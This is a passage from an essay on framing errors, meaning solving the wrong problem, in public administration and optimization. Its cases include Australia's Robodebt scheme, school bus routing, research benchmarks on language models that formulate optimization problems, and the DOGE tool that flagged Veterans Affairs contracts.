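If the answer to the first question is yes, the fault lies in the data or the execution. If the first answer is no and the other two are yes, the organization made a framing error. If only the second answer is yes, the people responsible got what they wanted and their critics want something else, which is a political disagreement. If all three answers are no, the system may have been unable to prevent the harm.

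"Perfect data" here means an error-free version of the data the formulation requires, not complete knowledge of the world. A hospital that ranks patients by cost could have every bill correct and still pass over the sickest people.

Answering the second question usually requires some guesswork, but Obermeyer and colleagues answered it by experiment for the American health algorithm. When they changed the target from cost to illness, the new model selected sicker patients. The manufacturer worked with them on a better target, so the answer to the third question was also yes, which makes the algorithm an unusually clear example of a framing error.

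Most cases are messier because one project can do several kinds of harm for different reasons. It is best to ask the questions about each harm separately, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

The Australian government ran the scheme popularly known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, published its report in July 2023. The scheme's software was "hand-coded", a term that *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses for systems whose rules are written directly by people and not learned from data. Officials therefore chose the scheme's central rule themselves.

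Under Australian law, a person's benefit depends on what they actually earned in each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had the fortnightly earnings people reported. The tax office had employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole financial year. According to the Commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the department told people to go online and explain any difference between the two sets of figures. If a person did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure equally among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

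This example uses invented figures and a simplified benefit rule. Mia earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and gets $500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, Mia appears to have received 0.5 × ($500 − $100) = $200 too much each fortnight she claimed, or $2,600 in all. A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add, brings the bill to $2,860, even though she owes nothing.

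Mia's situation was ordinary. Professor Whiteford analyzed government data for the Commission and found that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income while the scheme was running, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Many people also received benefits for only part of the year. Whiteford argues in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is completely inconsistent with the social security policies governments have developed since the 1980s.

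Before Robodebt, Human Services had for years compared its records with the tax office's and used the differences as a reason to investigate. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year in which an overpayment seemed most likely, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. Robodebt's planners made averaging the default and proposed 866,857 reviews covering three financial years, with as little staff involvement as possible.

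### Data, execution and objective in Robodebt

Some of the harm came from bad execution. The system sometimes counted one employer twice or deleted income that people had declared, and the website occasionally broke down. Fixing these faults would have helped, but perfect tax records and flawless software would still have produced Mia's debt. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

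Missing replies were a predictable result of the plan, although one could argue that perfect execution would include an answer from every recipient, with payslips to replace the averages. The department asked about earnings from as long as five years earlier, but its own website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In its 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact. In a passage quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission inferred that if the full scheme went the same way, about 60 per cent of reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

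The second question is about the objective. The Commission found that decision-makers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved. If they had instead counted only verified debts, minus the cost of collecting them, an unverified average would not have counted. The same tax data would still have been useful for choosing which files to check, as in the older process. The answer is a qualified yes, because a new objective would have helped only if it also stopped officials from using averages as proof.

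Robodebt also failed to save money. Its planners expected to find large debts from past years, but staff had probably already recovered most of what was owed for those years. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Another $475 million in compensation was due to about 125,000 people before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The Commission also knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

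### Who knew that averaging was unlawful?

The answer to the third question depends on the person and the date. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, Human Services officials told ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, agreed that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes.

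Within two weeks, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal that did not mention averaging, stated that no legislation was required and claimed that the way income was assessed would not change. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. The Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have thought that the plan no longer involved averaging, or that it no longer needed new legislation for some other reason.

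A later investigation, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), gave a less uniform account. It examined six people referred by the Royal Commission. It accepted, as the Royal Commission had, that two of the officials who developed the scheme honestly saw no difference in principle between automatic averaging and the old practice of averaging as a last resort. Two officials at Social Services had at first thought a new law was necessary but changed their minds before the Cabinet committee met.

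Other officials deceived their colleagues or the scheme's overseers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers in 2015 about whether the scheme would use averaging. It made the same finding about Serena Wilson of Social Services, for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman during its 2017 investigation of the scheme. It referred neither of them for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence. It cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct, and accepted that Morrison had relied on the departments' advice.

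"Framing error" therefore reasonably describes what some people did in 2015, including the Cabinet ministers who were unaware of the averaging and the officials who thought it was normal practice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also blamed a rushed timetable and "profound ignorance" of social security law in the compliance branch. It thought competent independent legal advice would very likely have prevented the scheme from going ahead without a change in the law.

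Framing error becomes a much less convincing description after January 2017. By then the press had widely reported false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the minister about the inaccuracies that averaging caused. If the people in charge had simply misunderstood the problem, they could have said so then. Instead, ministers attacked the critics and the scheme continued. Human Services kept averaging despite tribunal decisions that an average alone could not prove a debt. In August 2018, outside solicitors advised in a draft that the practice was not permissible, but nobody finalized the advice or acted on it. The government stopped relying solely on averages in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that they could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income.

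Robodebt was partly a misframing and partly a policy that people pursued despite warnings. In a 2021 judgment in the victims' class action, Justice Murphy wrote that, between a stuff-up and a conspiracy, "one should usually choose a stuff up". That was a fair presumption at the time, but the Royal Commission had not yet produced its evidence about what officials had concealed. The dispute was also not only political, because a government's decision to be strict about overpayments doesn't entitle it to collect debts that people do not owe.

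### The two bus cases

In Louisville, realistic boarding times and earlier delivery of the routes would have prevented some of the late buses. But even perfect execution would have left pupils only five minutes to eat breakfast. The district had asked for a better student experience and soon had to close its schools, so this was a framing error made worse by bad execution.

In Boston, an objective that penalized large changes to school hours could have reduced the disruption to families, which better data would not have prevented. The district dropped the plan, but its officials still defended the trade-offs, so the case is partly a framing error and partly a disagreement about how much disruption to accept for better sleep and lower costs.

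### Is there a right problem to find?

In their 1973 article *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that most public policy problems have no single right definition. This complicates the idea of solving the wrong problem, which seems to imply that a right one exists. They called planning problems "wicked", meaning that they resist definition. Poverty, unlike a chess problem, has no fixed rules or recognizable solution, and the way people explain it largely determines what they will do about it. Those who blame a lack of skills will propose training, and those who blame a weak economy will propose creating jobs.

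Rittel and Webber added that a wicked problem has no natural stopping point, that its solutions are better or worse but never true or false, and that every serious attempt to solve it has consequences nobody can fully undo. If they are right, a critic who says a city solved the wrong problem may only mean that they would have preferred it to solve a different one.

This objection weakens the second question most. After almost any bad outcome, someone can name an objective that would have avoided it, so a "yes" means little unless people could reasonably have chosen that objective at the time. Robodebt passes this stricter test because the older process already existed and lawyers had warned about the scheme before it began.

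Ackoff objected to treating problems one at a time. Ackoff (1979), in *The Future of Operational Research is Past*, criticized the field's concept of optimization and its pursuit of objectivity. Pidd (2001), in *The futures of OR*, takes up Ackoff's idea that organizations face "messes", from which analysts pick out particular issues, and warns that an apparent solution to one problem can cause difficulties elsewhere. Boston's school hours were a mess in this sense, since teenagers' sleep, bus costs and parents' jobs all depended on one another. Solving one of those problems perfectly while holding the others fixed may be of little use to the city.

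Pidd also says that talk of improvement raises the question "improvement for whom?" and warns that analysts can use rationality as a weapon by treating anyone who disagrees with the result as irrational. An expert who dislikes a policy can misuse the term "framing error" in the same way, by presenting a difference in values as a technical fault. The third question offers some protection, because its answer depends on what the people responsible wanted, not on what the expert would have preferred.

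The best reply to Rittel, Webber and Ackoff is that some framings fail by their own authors' standards. The law that Robodebt was supposed to enforce required the use of actual fortnightly income. Britain's liver scheme aimed to gain life-years, but its score counted only the first five years. A reader can see that these formulations departed from their stated aims, even without knowing the one right way to define poverty or allocate livers.

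Judging an agency by its own standards addresses only some of the cases that people complain about. An agency that wants something harmful and gets it has made no framing error by this test, however strong the moral case against it. In New York, the fire department used response times without knowing how they related to deaths, which was a weakness by its own standards. Whether quiet districts deserved the same response times as busy ones was a question of values that the test can't settle.

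People's later statements are also unreliable evidence of what they wanted. Pidd cites the economist Herbert Simon's criticism that models of decision-making assume stable preferences, when people's preferences change. A manager who says "this isn't what we wanted" may have changed their mind or be trying to avoid blame, and one who defends the result may be protecting a career. Aims written down before the launch, like those on Louisville's form, are better evidence.

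### How common are framing errors?

Practitioners say framing errors are common, but nobody has a reliable rate. The best-known evidence is RAND's 2024 study *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, based on interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers with at least five years' experience. TechSpot reported that the "first and most common" cause of failure was that people in the industry misunderstood or miscommunicated what problem the AI was supposed to solve and what the technology could do.

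ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure* describes one of RAND's examples, in which a business asks for a model to set a product's price. Suppose each item costs $8 to make, and the firm can sell 100 at $10 or 60 at $14. A model that maximizes sales will set the price at $10, for a profit of $200. The firm would make $360 at $14, so if it wanted profit, the framing loss is $160.

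The study can't show how often this happens. Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that the sample was small and that most interviewees were engineers who did not manage anyone, so the results may overstate leaders' failures. Executives might have described the same projects differently. The interviewees also knew the projects had failed, which makes a bad objective look more obvious than it was. The leading cause of failure in the study is broader than framing error, because it includes mistaken beliefs about what AI can do.

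News reports on the RAND study often repeated the claim that 80 per cent of AI projects fail. The study took that figure from earlier estimates, and its interviews could not have produced it. Even if the figure is right, it covers failures from every cause, including poor data and weak infrastructure, so it is not a rate of framing errors.

In Stanford HAI's *Why Corporate AI Projects Succeed or Fail*, Arvind Karunakaran, who studies companies that build their own AI tools, traces many disappointing projects to the first contacts between developers and other employees. This fits with what happened at CarCorp, but his explanation doesn't include a count of how many projects failed this way.

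Databases of AI incidents have a different weakness. The AI Incident Database, for example, relies heavily on press reports, so it overrepresents harms that are dramatic or easy to see. A researcher who applied the three questions to its entries would learn what share of reported incidents involved a framing error, but not what share of AI systems contain one. Short press reports also seldom include the objective function or the organization's goal, so answers to the second and third questions would be mostly guesswork.

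Surveys of failed projects also leave out projects that their owners consider successful. The American health algorithm would have counted as a success until Obermeyer and colleagues examined it. Throughout 2016, Robodebt's managers told their minister that it was producing record numbers of reviews and large savings, so a survey that year of the government's failed technology projects would probably have left it out.

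## Can language models formulate the right problem?

Kimball's busy statistician answered an engineer's question without noticing that it was the wrong one. People can now take such questions to a language model. A manager describes a need in ordinary words. The model writes the decision variables, constraints and objective function, turns them into code, and runs a solver, a conventional program that finds the best solution to a precisely stated problem. If the code fails, the model reads the error message and tries again. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* that this arrangement keeps the solver's mathematical guarantees only if the formulation is correct.

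### An optimal answer to a different problem

Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, give a small example of an incorrect formulation. A factory chooses how many motors to make, x, and how many machines to assemble, y. Each motor is worth 2 and each machine 5, so the software must

maximize 2x + 5y, subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4.

The first constraint is the factory's production capacity and the second is a limit on handling. The best plan in whole numbers is x = 0 and y = 3, which is worth 15. The program runs without error and the solver reports an optimal solution. But every machine needs a motor, and this plan includes none because the formulation lacks the constraint x ≥ y. With that constraint, the best plan is two motors and two machines, worth 14.

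The impossible plan has the higher score. Leaving out a constraint can never make the best score worse, so a manager who looks only at the total may see the mistake as an improvement.

*SemOPT* (2026) distinguishes syntactic errors, which stop a program from running or leave the solver without a possible solution, from semantic errors, where the program runs but doesn't represent the problem described. Error messages help only with syntactic errors. Peran and colleagues attributed only 21–31 per cent of failures to pure coding errors. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined programs that returned wrong solutions without any warning, and found that the solvers had worked correctly and that essentially all the errors arose in translating the problem from words into a formal model.

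The motor constraint could be missing for two reasons. The manager may have written that every machine needs a motor, and the language model translated the description badly. Or the manager may have left this out because everyone at the factory knows it, so the formulation matches an incomplete description. The code is the same either way. Most tests of language models compare the program's best score with a reference answer to the problem as described, so they can at most detect a bad translation, not an incomplete description.

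A good formulator fills in some rules that nobody states. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, an older model, a problem about sending as much water as possible through a network of reservoirs. The model left out the rule that the water entering a reservoir along the way must equal the water leaving it. When they told it to formulate a standard maximum-flow problem, it included the rule. Their system first identifies which textbook problem a description resembles, then has language models translate the formulation and its solution back into words and look for absurdities. It averaged 64.3 per cent accuracy on five benchmarks, compared with 50.6 per cent for the best earlier prompting method they tested. The system works for rules that appear in textbooks, but is less likely to supply a fact that only the people at one factory know.

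### Programs that run and programs that are correct

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) define a silent failure as a program that runs and returns a solution satisfying its own constraints, but misrepresents the described problem. To measure how common silent failures are, they wrote 190 problems in which a retailer decides what to order and when. A typical problem has three to five products and 10 to 30 interacting constraints. For example, a short shelf life limits how early the retailer can order, while slow delivery limits how late it can order.

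Peran and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2's programs ran and returned a solution for 91.1 per cent of these problems, but only 0.5 per cent of its programs were correct, or about one in the whole set. The strongest model in the study, a version of Claude Opus, wrote programs that returned a solution for fewer of the problems, 72.1 per cent, but 22.6 per cent were correct.

Those results are a poor guide to what current models can do, because they date from February 2026 and the problems deliberately combine rules that models tend to get wrong. But they do show that a successful run proves little. Scores on older benchmarks are much higher, at up to 97 per cent for simple exercises and 57 per cent for industrial problems. However, Peran and colleagues report that benchmark answer keys are wrong in 15 to 54 per cent of cases.

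Lian and colleagues' remedy starts with a prompt that makes the model write out the mathematics before the code. A separate program then changes one number at a time and solves the problem again. For the library van, it might multiply the driver's 35-hour limit by 0.001, which leaves about two minutes a week. If the van can still lend nearly as many books under the new best plan, the limit is probably missing from the code. When the result changes by less than 5 per cent, the program flags a possible missing constraint and prompts the model to repair the code. When the result changes by more than 30 per cent, or no plan is possible any more, the program marks the constraint as present. It records anything in between but takes no action.

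This test requires neither a known correct answer nor a language model's review of its own work, in which the model may overlook the same things again. With the staged prompt, the number test and better recovery from crashes, all of Claude Opus's programs ran, but only 31.1 per cent were correct, up from 22.6 per cent.

### What the number test misses

The test also raises false alarms. Suppose the van can park at either of two equally busy shopping centres, and one of them allows it only ten hours a week. If that allowance is cut to almost nothing, the van goes to the other centre and loans hardly change, so the test wrongly reports that the constraint is missing.

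Li and Hai (2026) rebuilt the test in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* and ran it on formulations they knew to be correct. It flagged 54.9 per cent of them. They also proved that changing the threshold cannot fix this unless the threshold is so low that the test never flags anything. False alarms are harmful because they prompt changes to programs that were already correct.

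Li and Hai's alternative is to test whether a formulation behaves as it should. For example, a bigger budget should never make the best plan worse. If a program only minimizes the cost of meeting demand, zero demand should cost nothing. If two products play the same role in the problem, swapping all their figures should leave the total unchanged. A correct formulation passes every such test, so any failure proves there is an error. The tests flagged none of the 326 correct formulations and caught 56.1 per cent of the main formulation errors that Li and Hai had planted.

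They also prove that such tests can't detect some errors. If a program consistently reads a figure in minutes as hours, raising the figure still moves the answer in the right direction, so every test that varies this figure alone will pass. Swapping two products' figures can reveal the mistake, but only if the problem contains a suitable pair. The tests also can't detect an extra constraint that makes no difference in any of the cases tested.

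The guarantee against false alarms holds only if the tester correctly identifies the role of each number in the description. Li and Hai examined 155 alarms raised when a language model identified these roles, all about programs that had given the right final answer. Only 23.2 per cent came from real structural defects. Most of the others arose because the model had mislabelled a number's role.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, use logical proof instead of trial changes. Their software searches for a decision that the model's written mathematics allows and its code forbids, or the reverse, and for pairs of decisions that the two rank differently. If it proves that none exist, the mathematics and the code describe the same problem. Tests that change one number at a time can miss such a conflict, because a program can pass every one of them and still allow decisions that the mathematics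 rules out.

The mathematics and code that a language model writes for a problem can agree with each other and both be wrong. Across 3,034 problems, logical checking and repair raised the share of outputs in which the two matched from 43.2 to 88.2 per cent, but the share that matched and also gave the right answer rose only from 25.2 to 40.2 per cent. After checking and repair, the mathematics and code in nearly half of all outputs therefore agreed on an answer different from the benchmark's. Both may have omitted the same requirement, for example.

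### Errors in the objective

Errors in the objective function come closest to a misframed goal. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts formulation and coding errors into 83 types, 18 of which concern the objective. The direction can be wrong, so that the van's software minimizes loans instead of maximizing them. A term such as the cost of fuel can be missing or misstated. The code can also optimize something other than the correctly written objective.

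Comparing final answers doesn't reliably expose these errors or the other types. For some models, up to 31.1 per cent of the outputs that matched the reference answer still contained an error. For instance, a program that allows the town to buy 2.7 vans will still match the reference answer whenever the best number is whole.

Specialists labelled 6,292 outputs from 13 language models. They found errors in the objective in only 92, compared with 1,126 for decision variables, 571 for constraints and 675 for code. Objective errors therefore made up less than 4 per cent of these error labels. They were probably rare in large part because benchmark problems usually state what to maximize, so the model only has to copy the goal.

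Li and colleagues also built a detector in which separate language-model checkers examine the objective, variables, constraints and code. It found objective errors more reliably than a single checker, scoring 0.54 against 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It raised fewer false alarms, but still reported at least one error in about 15 per cent of correct formulations.

### Thirty-one paid projects

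Clients usually provide a brief, some spreadsheets and a good deal of unwritten knowledge rather than a fully specified problem. *OR-License* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) recreates these conditions in a benchmark of 31 tasks from ten industries, taken from commissioned projects worth $3.68 million in total. The language model gets the original brief and data with identifying details removed, and it can write and run code. It must ask a simulated client for any other information it needs.

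The simulated client has a list of facts that the real client knew. One language model selects the facts relevant to a question, fixed rules determine which of those facts the client may disclose, and another language model writes the reply. Each reply can reveal at most three new facts, and the client gives no advice on mathematics. Specialists judged about 95 per cent of the replies to ordinary questions to be complete, accurate and within the client's role.

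A hidden program then checks the submitted plans against the original requirements. If a plan breaks any requirement in any test case, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the plan's quality relative to the solution that human experts delivered and the client accepted, where 1 means equally good. The overall score is the average over all tasks, which equals the share of valid deliveries multiplied by their average quality.

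Wang and colleagues tested 11 models, with five runs on each task. These are five of them:

| Model | Valid deliveries | Quality of valid deliveries (experts = 100%) | Overall score (experts = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 88.4% | 97.9% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 84.5% | 100.6% | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 82.6% | 100.4% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 77.4% | 100.0% | 0.77 |
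| Hy3 (Tencent) | 45.2% | 96.9% | 0.44 |

When models delivered valid plans, these were about as good as the experts'. Even Hy3, which failed more than half the time, produced valid plans that came within about 3 per cent of the experts'. Each model's quality figure covers only the tasks it completed, which may have been the easier ones. Still, about 86 per cent of Grok 4.6's shortfall came from invalid deliveries, and very little from valid plans that were worse than the experts'.

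Specialists reviewed records of the models' work and classified each error by where it began. Coding and delivery was the largest category for only two of the 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3, at about a third of each model's errors. Claude Opus 5's largest category was fixed constraints, at 42.7 per cent of its errors. Grok 4.6 made 69.0 per cent of its errors in either the objective or the handling of uncertainty, which includes what a planner can know when making a decision.

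That last figure combines two categories, and the specialists who labelled outputs for OptArgus used a different scheme. The two studies are therefore not strictly comparable, but the contrast with OptArgus's 4 per cent is still large. Models seem to have much more trouble with a goal when they must piece it together from a client's documents and answers.

The timing of the models' questions may be part of the problem. Between 86.7 and 98.3 per cent of each model's questions came before it had written any solver code, but the later ones were often useful. When Tencent's Hy4 preview asked a question after building a complete plan that had not yet passed its own checks, the answer led to a confirmed fix about 71 per cent of the time. For questions at the start, the figure was between 11 and 37 per cent, depending on the model. Late questions have an advantage in this comparison because they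 tend to be about a specific fault. But Kimball's engineer also found his mistake late, from one strange result, and a model that asks all its questions at the start can't use a strange result in this way.

### Was the description right?

The library council could ask a language model for a timetable that maximizes the number of books lent within 35 hours of driving. If the model formulated this request faithfully, the resulting timetable would keep the van parked at the shopping centre. The formulation would pass the number test, Li and Hai's tests and a logical comparison of the mathematics with the code, because none of these checks whether the request itself is right.

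OR-License goes further than the others because a model has to discover facts that the brief leaves out. But its hidden program scores plans against the original project's objective. If the client had asked for the wrong thing and accepted a solution to it, a model would score well by repeating the mistake and gain nothing by talking the client out of it. A benchmark with a fixed objective can't reward what RAND's researchers did in New York, where they began by setting aside the popular request for a new communications system and looking for the real cause of the delays.

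Testing whether a language model can formulate the right problem is hard, because somebody has to establish what the client should have asked for. A few documented cases might be suitable. For instance, a tester could give a model the form on which Louisville's school district set out its aims, along with the routing company's reply, and see whether the model notices that the reply leaves out crowding and ride length.

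Bouscary and colleagues address incomplete descriptions by learning from the changes people make to a plan after seeing it. In the factory example, a user who receives the plan for three machines and no motors changes it to two of each. Many formulations are consistent with this correction. Adding the constraint x ≥ y would explain it, but so would raising the value of a motor from 2 to 3, since the user's plan would then be worth 16 and the original 15. A new situation can reveal that the second repair is wrong. If the handling limit drops from 4 to 3, the formulation with the higher motor value again recommends three machines and no motors.

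Their system, TACIT, uses a language model to suggest repairs that make sense in the real world, such as "each machine needs a motor", and uses optimization to set the numbers and test each repair against the corrections. They tested it on 38 scenarios in which they had altered or removed part of a known formulation. Each run had 128 examples to learn from, a mixture of original plans and users' versions. A repair counted as successful only if its plans were valid and within 1 per cent of the best on all 256 new examples. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the language model, TACIT succeeded in at least one of five runs for 30 of the 38 scenarios, while the language model alone did so for 23. Averaged over all runs, the success rate was 64.2 per cent for TACIT and 46.8 per cent for the language model alone.

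The corrections in these experiments came from the known formulation, so they always pointed towards the right problem. When Bouscary and colleagues tested corrections that were up to 5 per cent worse than the best plan, the success rate fell by only 4.8 percentage points. A user with the wrong aim is a more serious difficulty. Council staff who are pleased with 900 loans a week will not correct the timetable, so TACIT will have nothing to learn from. In Boston, the families who would have had to rearrange their mornings were not the people editing the school timetable.

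None of these studies measures whether language models make framing errors more or less common. The models could reduce such errors by making it easier to compare several formulations of the same need. They could also increase them, because a manager no longer has to explain the problem to a specialist who might object to the framing.

### Contracts marked "munchable"

In February 2025 a US executive order gave government agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and other services to veterans, had about 76,000 contracts. On 17 March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, joined the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group then run by Elon Musk. The next day he wrote the first version of a tool for sorting the contracts. ProPublica, an investigative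 news organization, later obtained the code and the list of contracts it had flagged.

Lavingia's tool prompted a language model to label a contract "munchable", or suitable for cancellation, unless it was "directly supporting patient care". GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* explains that the instructions ranked contracts by their distance from the patient, which protected bedside nurses and made services several layers removed from veterans' care candidates for cutting. The instructions did not define "core medical/benefits" or what made a consultant necessary. They also required the model to judge whether prices were reasonable but gave no information about normal prices.

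The model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract. He worked with what was available, as did the data scientists who built targets from whatever records they had.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Some of its mistakes were factual. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the correct figures. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected these errors.

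Other mistakes followed from the instruction. The tool flagged contracts for internet service because the model classified them as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It flagged a compliance contract even though its output described the services as essential for accurate medical records and billing. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model had found no details of that contract and classified the work as administrative anyway.

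More complete data might have saved the ceiling lifts, because the contract itself described them as critical safety devices. The cut to the internet service looks more like a framing error, because the service really is removed from direct patient care and more data would not have changed that. A different question, such as whether a hospital could operate without the service, would probably have spared it even with the same model and the same 2,500 words.

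Lavingia told ProPublica that "mistakes were made", while the VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia also said that DOGE had not wanted to cut contracts if this would make the VA less efficient or force it to hire more staff. Yet the tool flagged more than 500 contracts because it classified their work as something VA staff could easily do, while the VA had a hiring freeze. ProPublica also found that every clarification added to the instructions because of past errors was meant to make the tool flag more contracts, and nobody seems to have made a similar correction for contracts it should have spared.

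The language model let one engineer apply the test of closeness to patients to thousands of contracts within days, but the test did not come from the model. Lavingia said that reviewing the contracts by hand in 30 days would have been impossible, and he doubted that it was really possible even with code. People reviewing them by hand would probably have questioned the test when they reached the first internet bill.

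Lavingia's main defence was that VA employees reviewed the list and that no contract ended without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. If they did so carefully, the tool's errors may have done little more than waste their time.

There is little evidence about those reviews. ProPublica confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research, but this does not show that the tool caused the cancellations. Before Lavingia arrived, VA employees sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cut, and an internal email limited their justification to 255 characters. It is unclear whether those limits still applied to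 his list, where he had put the "munchable" contracts at the top. Many people inside the VA told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions.

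## What can be done while the problem is being framed?

A framing error is easiest to correct before an organization commits to one version of the problem. In *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, Ralph Kilmann and Ian Mitroff suspect that most consultants arrive too late for that. Some clients have already decided what the problem is, and others have also chosen the solution and only want help carrying it out. Software suppliers can be in the same position. Louisville's school district had already set its start times by the time its routing company asked how many pupils actually rode the buses.

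### Discussion before modelling

Problem structuring methods grew out of a worry that mathematical models could not handle the wicked problems Rittel and Webber described. Dyson, O'Brien and Shah's *Soft OR and Practice* lists the methods' common features: they use diagrams more than equations, involve the people a decision affects, and aim for learning and commitment instead of an optimum.

A leading example is soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland developed after finding the methods of systems engineering too mechanistic. In its classic form it has seven steps. For the library van, they might go like this:

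1. Explore the situation without naming a problem yet. Staff ride in the van and talk to drivers and residents.
2. Draw a "rich picture" of the people involved, their connections and their worries. It would include the care homes and the main library.
3. Write a "root definition" of each system that somebody might want. One could be a service that brings books to residents who cannot get to a library, and another a service that increases borrowing. For each, the group notes who benefits, who does the work, what the service changes, what outlook makes it worthwhile, who could stop it, and what it has to take as given.
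4. Work out what activities each definition requires. For the first, somebody has to find out which residents cannot get to a library.
5. Compare those activities with what really happens. Nobody at the council keeps such a list.
6. Agree on changes that are both desirable and feasible.
7. Make the changes.

The fifth step would probably expose the van's framing error, because the first definition requires a list of residents and the council has only a count of loans.

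Richard Mason and Mitroff's method, strategic assumption surfacing and testing, relies more on argument. The organizers put people who think alike in the same group, so that the groups differ as much as possible. Each group names the people its favoured plan depends on and asks what has to be true of them for the plan to work. It then rates how important each assumption is and how sure the group is of it. The groups debate the assumptions that are important but doubtful, then try to agree on a shared set. The plan to park at the shopping centre assumes that the borrowers there have no other library, which the driver could check in a morning by asking them.

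Kilmann and Mitroff describe a similar procedure and illustrate it with an anecdote about a hotel whose guests complained about slow lifts. An engineer proposed faster lifts or more of them, either of which would be very expensive. A psychologist thought the guests were bored, so the manager put up mirrors beside the lifts, and most of the complaints stopped. For such a problem, Kilmann and Mitroff would gather 15 to 20 people, including engineers, psychologists, decorators and some of the annoyed guests. Each profession would define the problem separately before the debate, and one or two people from each group would then work out a common definition. The guests should be included because they can say whether the wait bores them or makes them miss trains, and mirrors solve only the first problem.

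The evidence for these methods comes largely from case reports, which can show that a workshop changed people's minds but seldom that the new framing was better. Kilmann and Mitroff call their own method effective based on consulting experience, without a comparison group. They also cite an estimate that fewer than 10 per cent of organizational development programmes included any evaluation. Dyson and colleagues cite John Mingers's view that such methods have proved their worth on complex problems, but they also report preliminary research suggesting that even the field's most practical journal contains little discussion of how analysts framed their problems.

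In a 1986 laboratory study, David Schweiger and colleagues compared groups that argued from opposing assumptions, groups with an appointed critic, and groups that sought consensus. Both kinds of argument led to better recommendations than consensus did, and arguing from opposing assumptions was the best way to bring good assumptions to light. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their decisions more readily. Lower acceptance is a drawback for a public body, whose plans can fail for lack of support.

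A more recent proposal focuses on individuals. In *A Protocol Mechanism for Solving the "Right" Strategic Problem*, Cummings and Nickerson (2024) hypothesize about when managers are likely to commit type III errors, drawing partly on theories that distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slower reasoning. They derive three criteria for a procedure and offer a protocol that meets them. They illustrate the protocol with one case study, so its effect on the number of errors is still unknown.

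### Four versions of one river

Even after a good discussion, somebody has to turn the stated aim into a formula. In *Rival framings* (2017), Quinn, Reed and colleagues tested what can go wrong at that stage, using the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs generate electricity, supply water to farms and protect Hanoi, whose dikes are 13.4 metres high, from floods. Full reservoirs produce more power but leave less room to hold back a flood.

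The procedure is to write several formulations of the same aims, optimize each one, and score each formulation's policies on the objectives of all the others. In Quinn and colleagues' study, each formulation yielded a range of policies that balanced power, water supply and flood protection differently. They scored the policies first on the simulated river flows used in the optimization, then on a new set 100 times as large.

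| Framing | How it judged a policy | How its policies did on other measures or new flows |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | By the worst of 50 simulated 20-year periods, with a steep penalty for high water | Good for power under every framing, but several let a 100-year flood over the dikes |
| Worst 1 per cent | By the result that only one year in 100 would exceed in badness | Protected Hanoi from that flood and kept flood damage low, but produced less power on average |
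| Average | By average results, except for the highest floods, which it judged as in the row above | Fairly good for power even in bad years, but flood protection got worse on the new flows |
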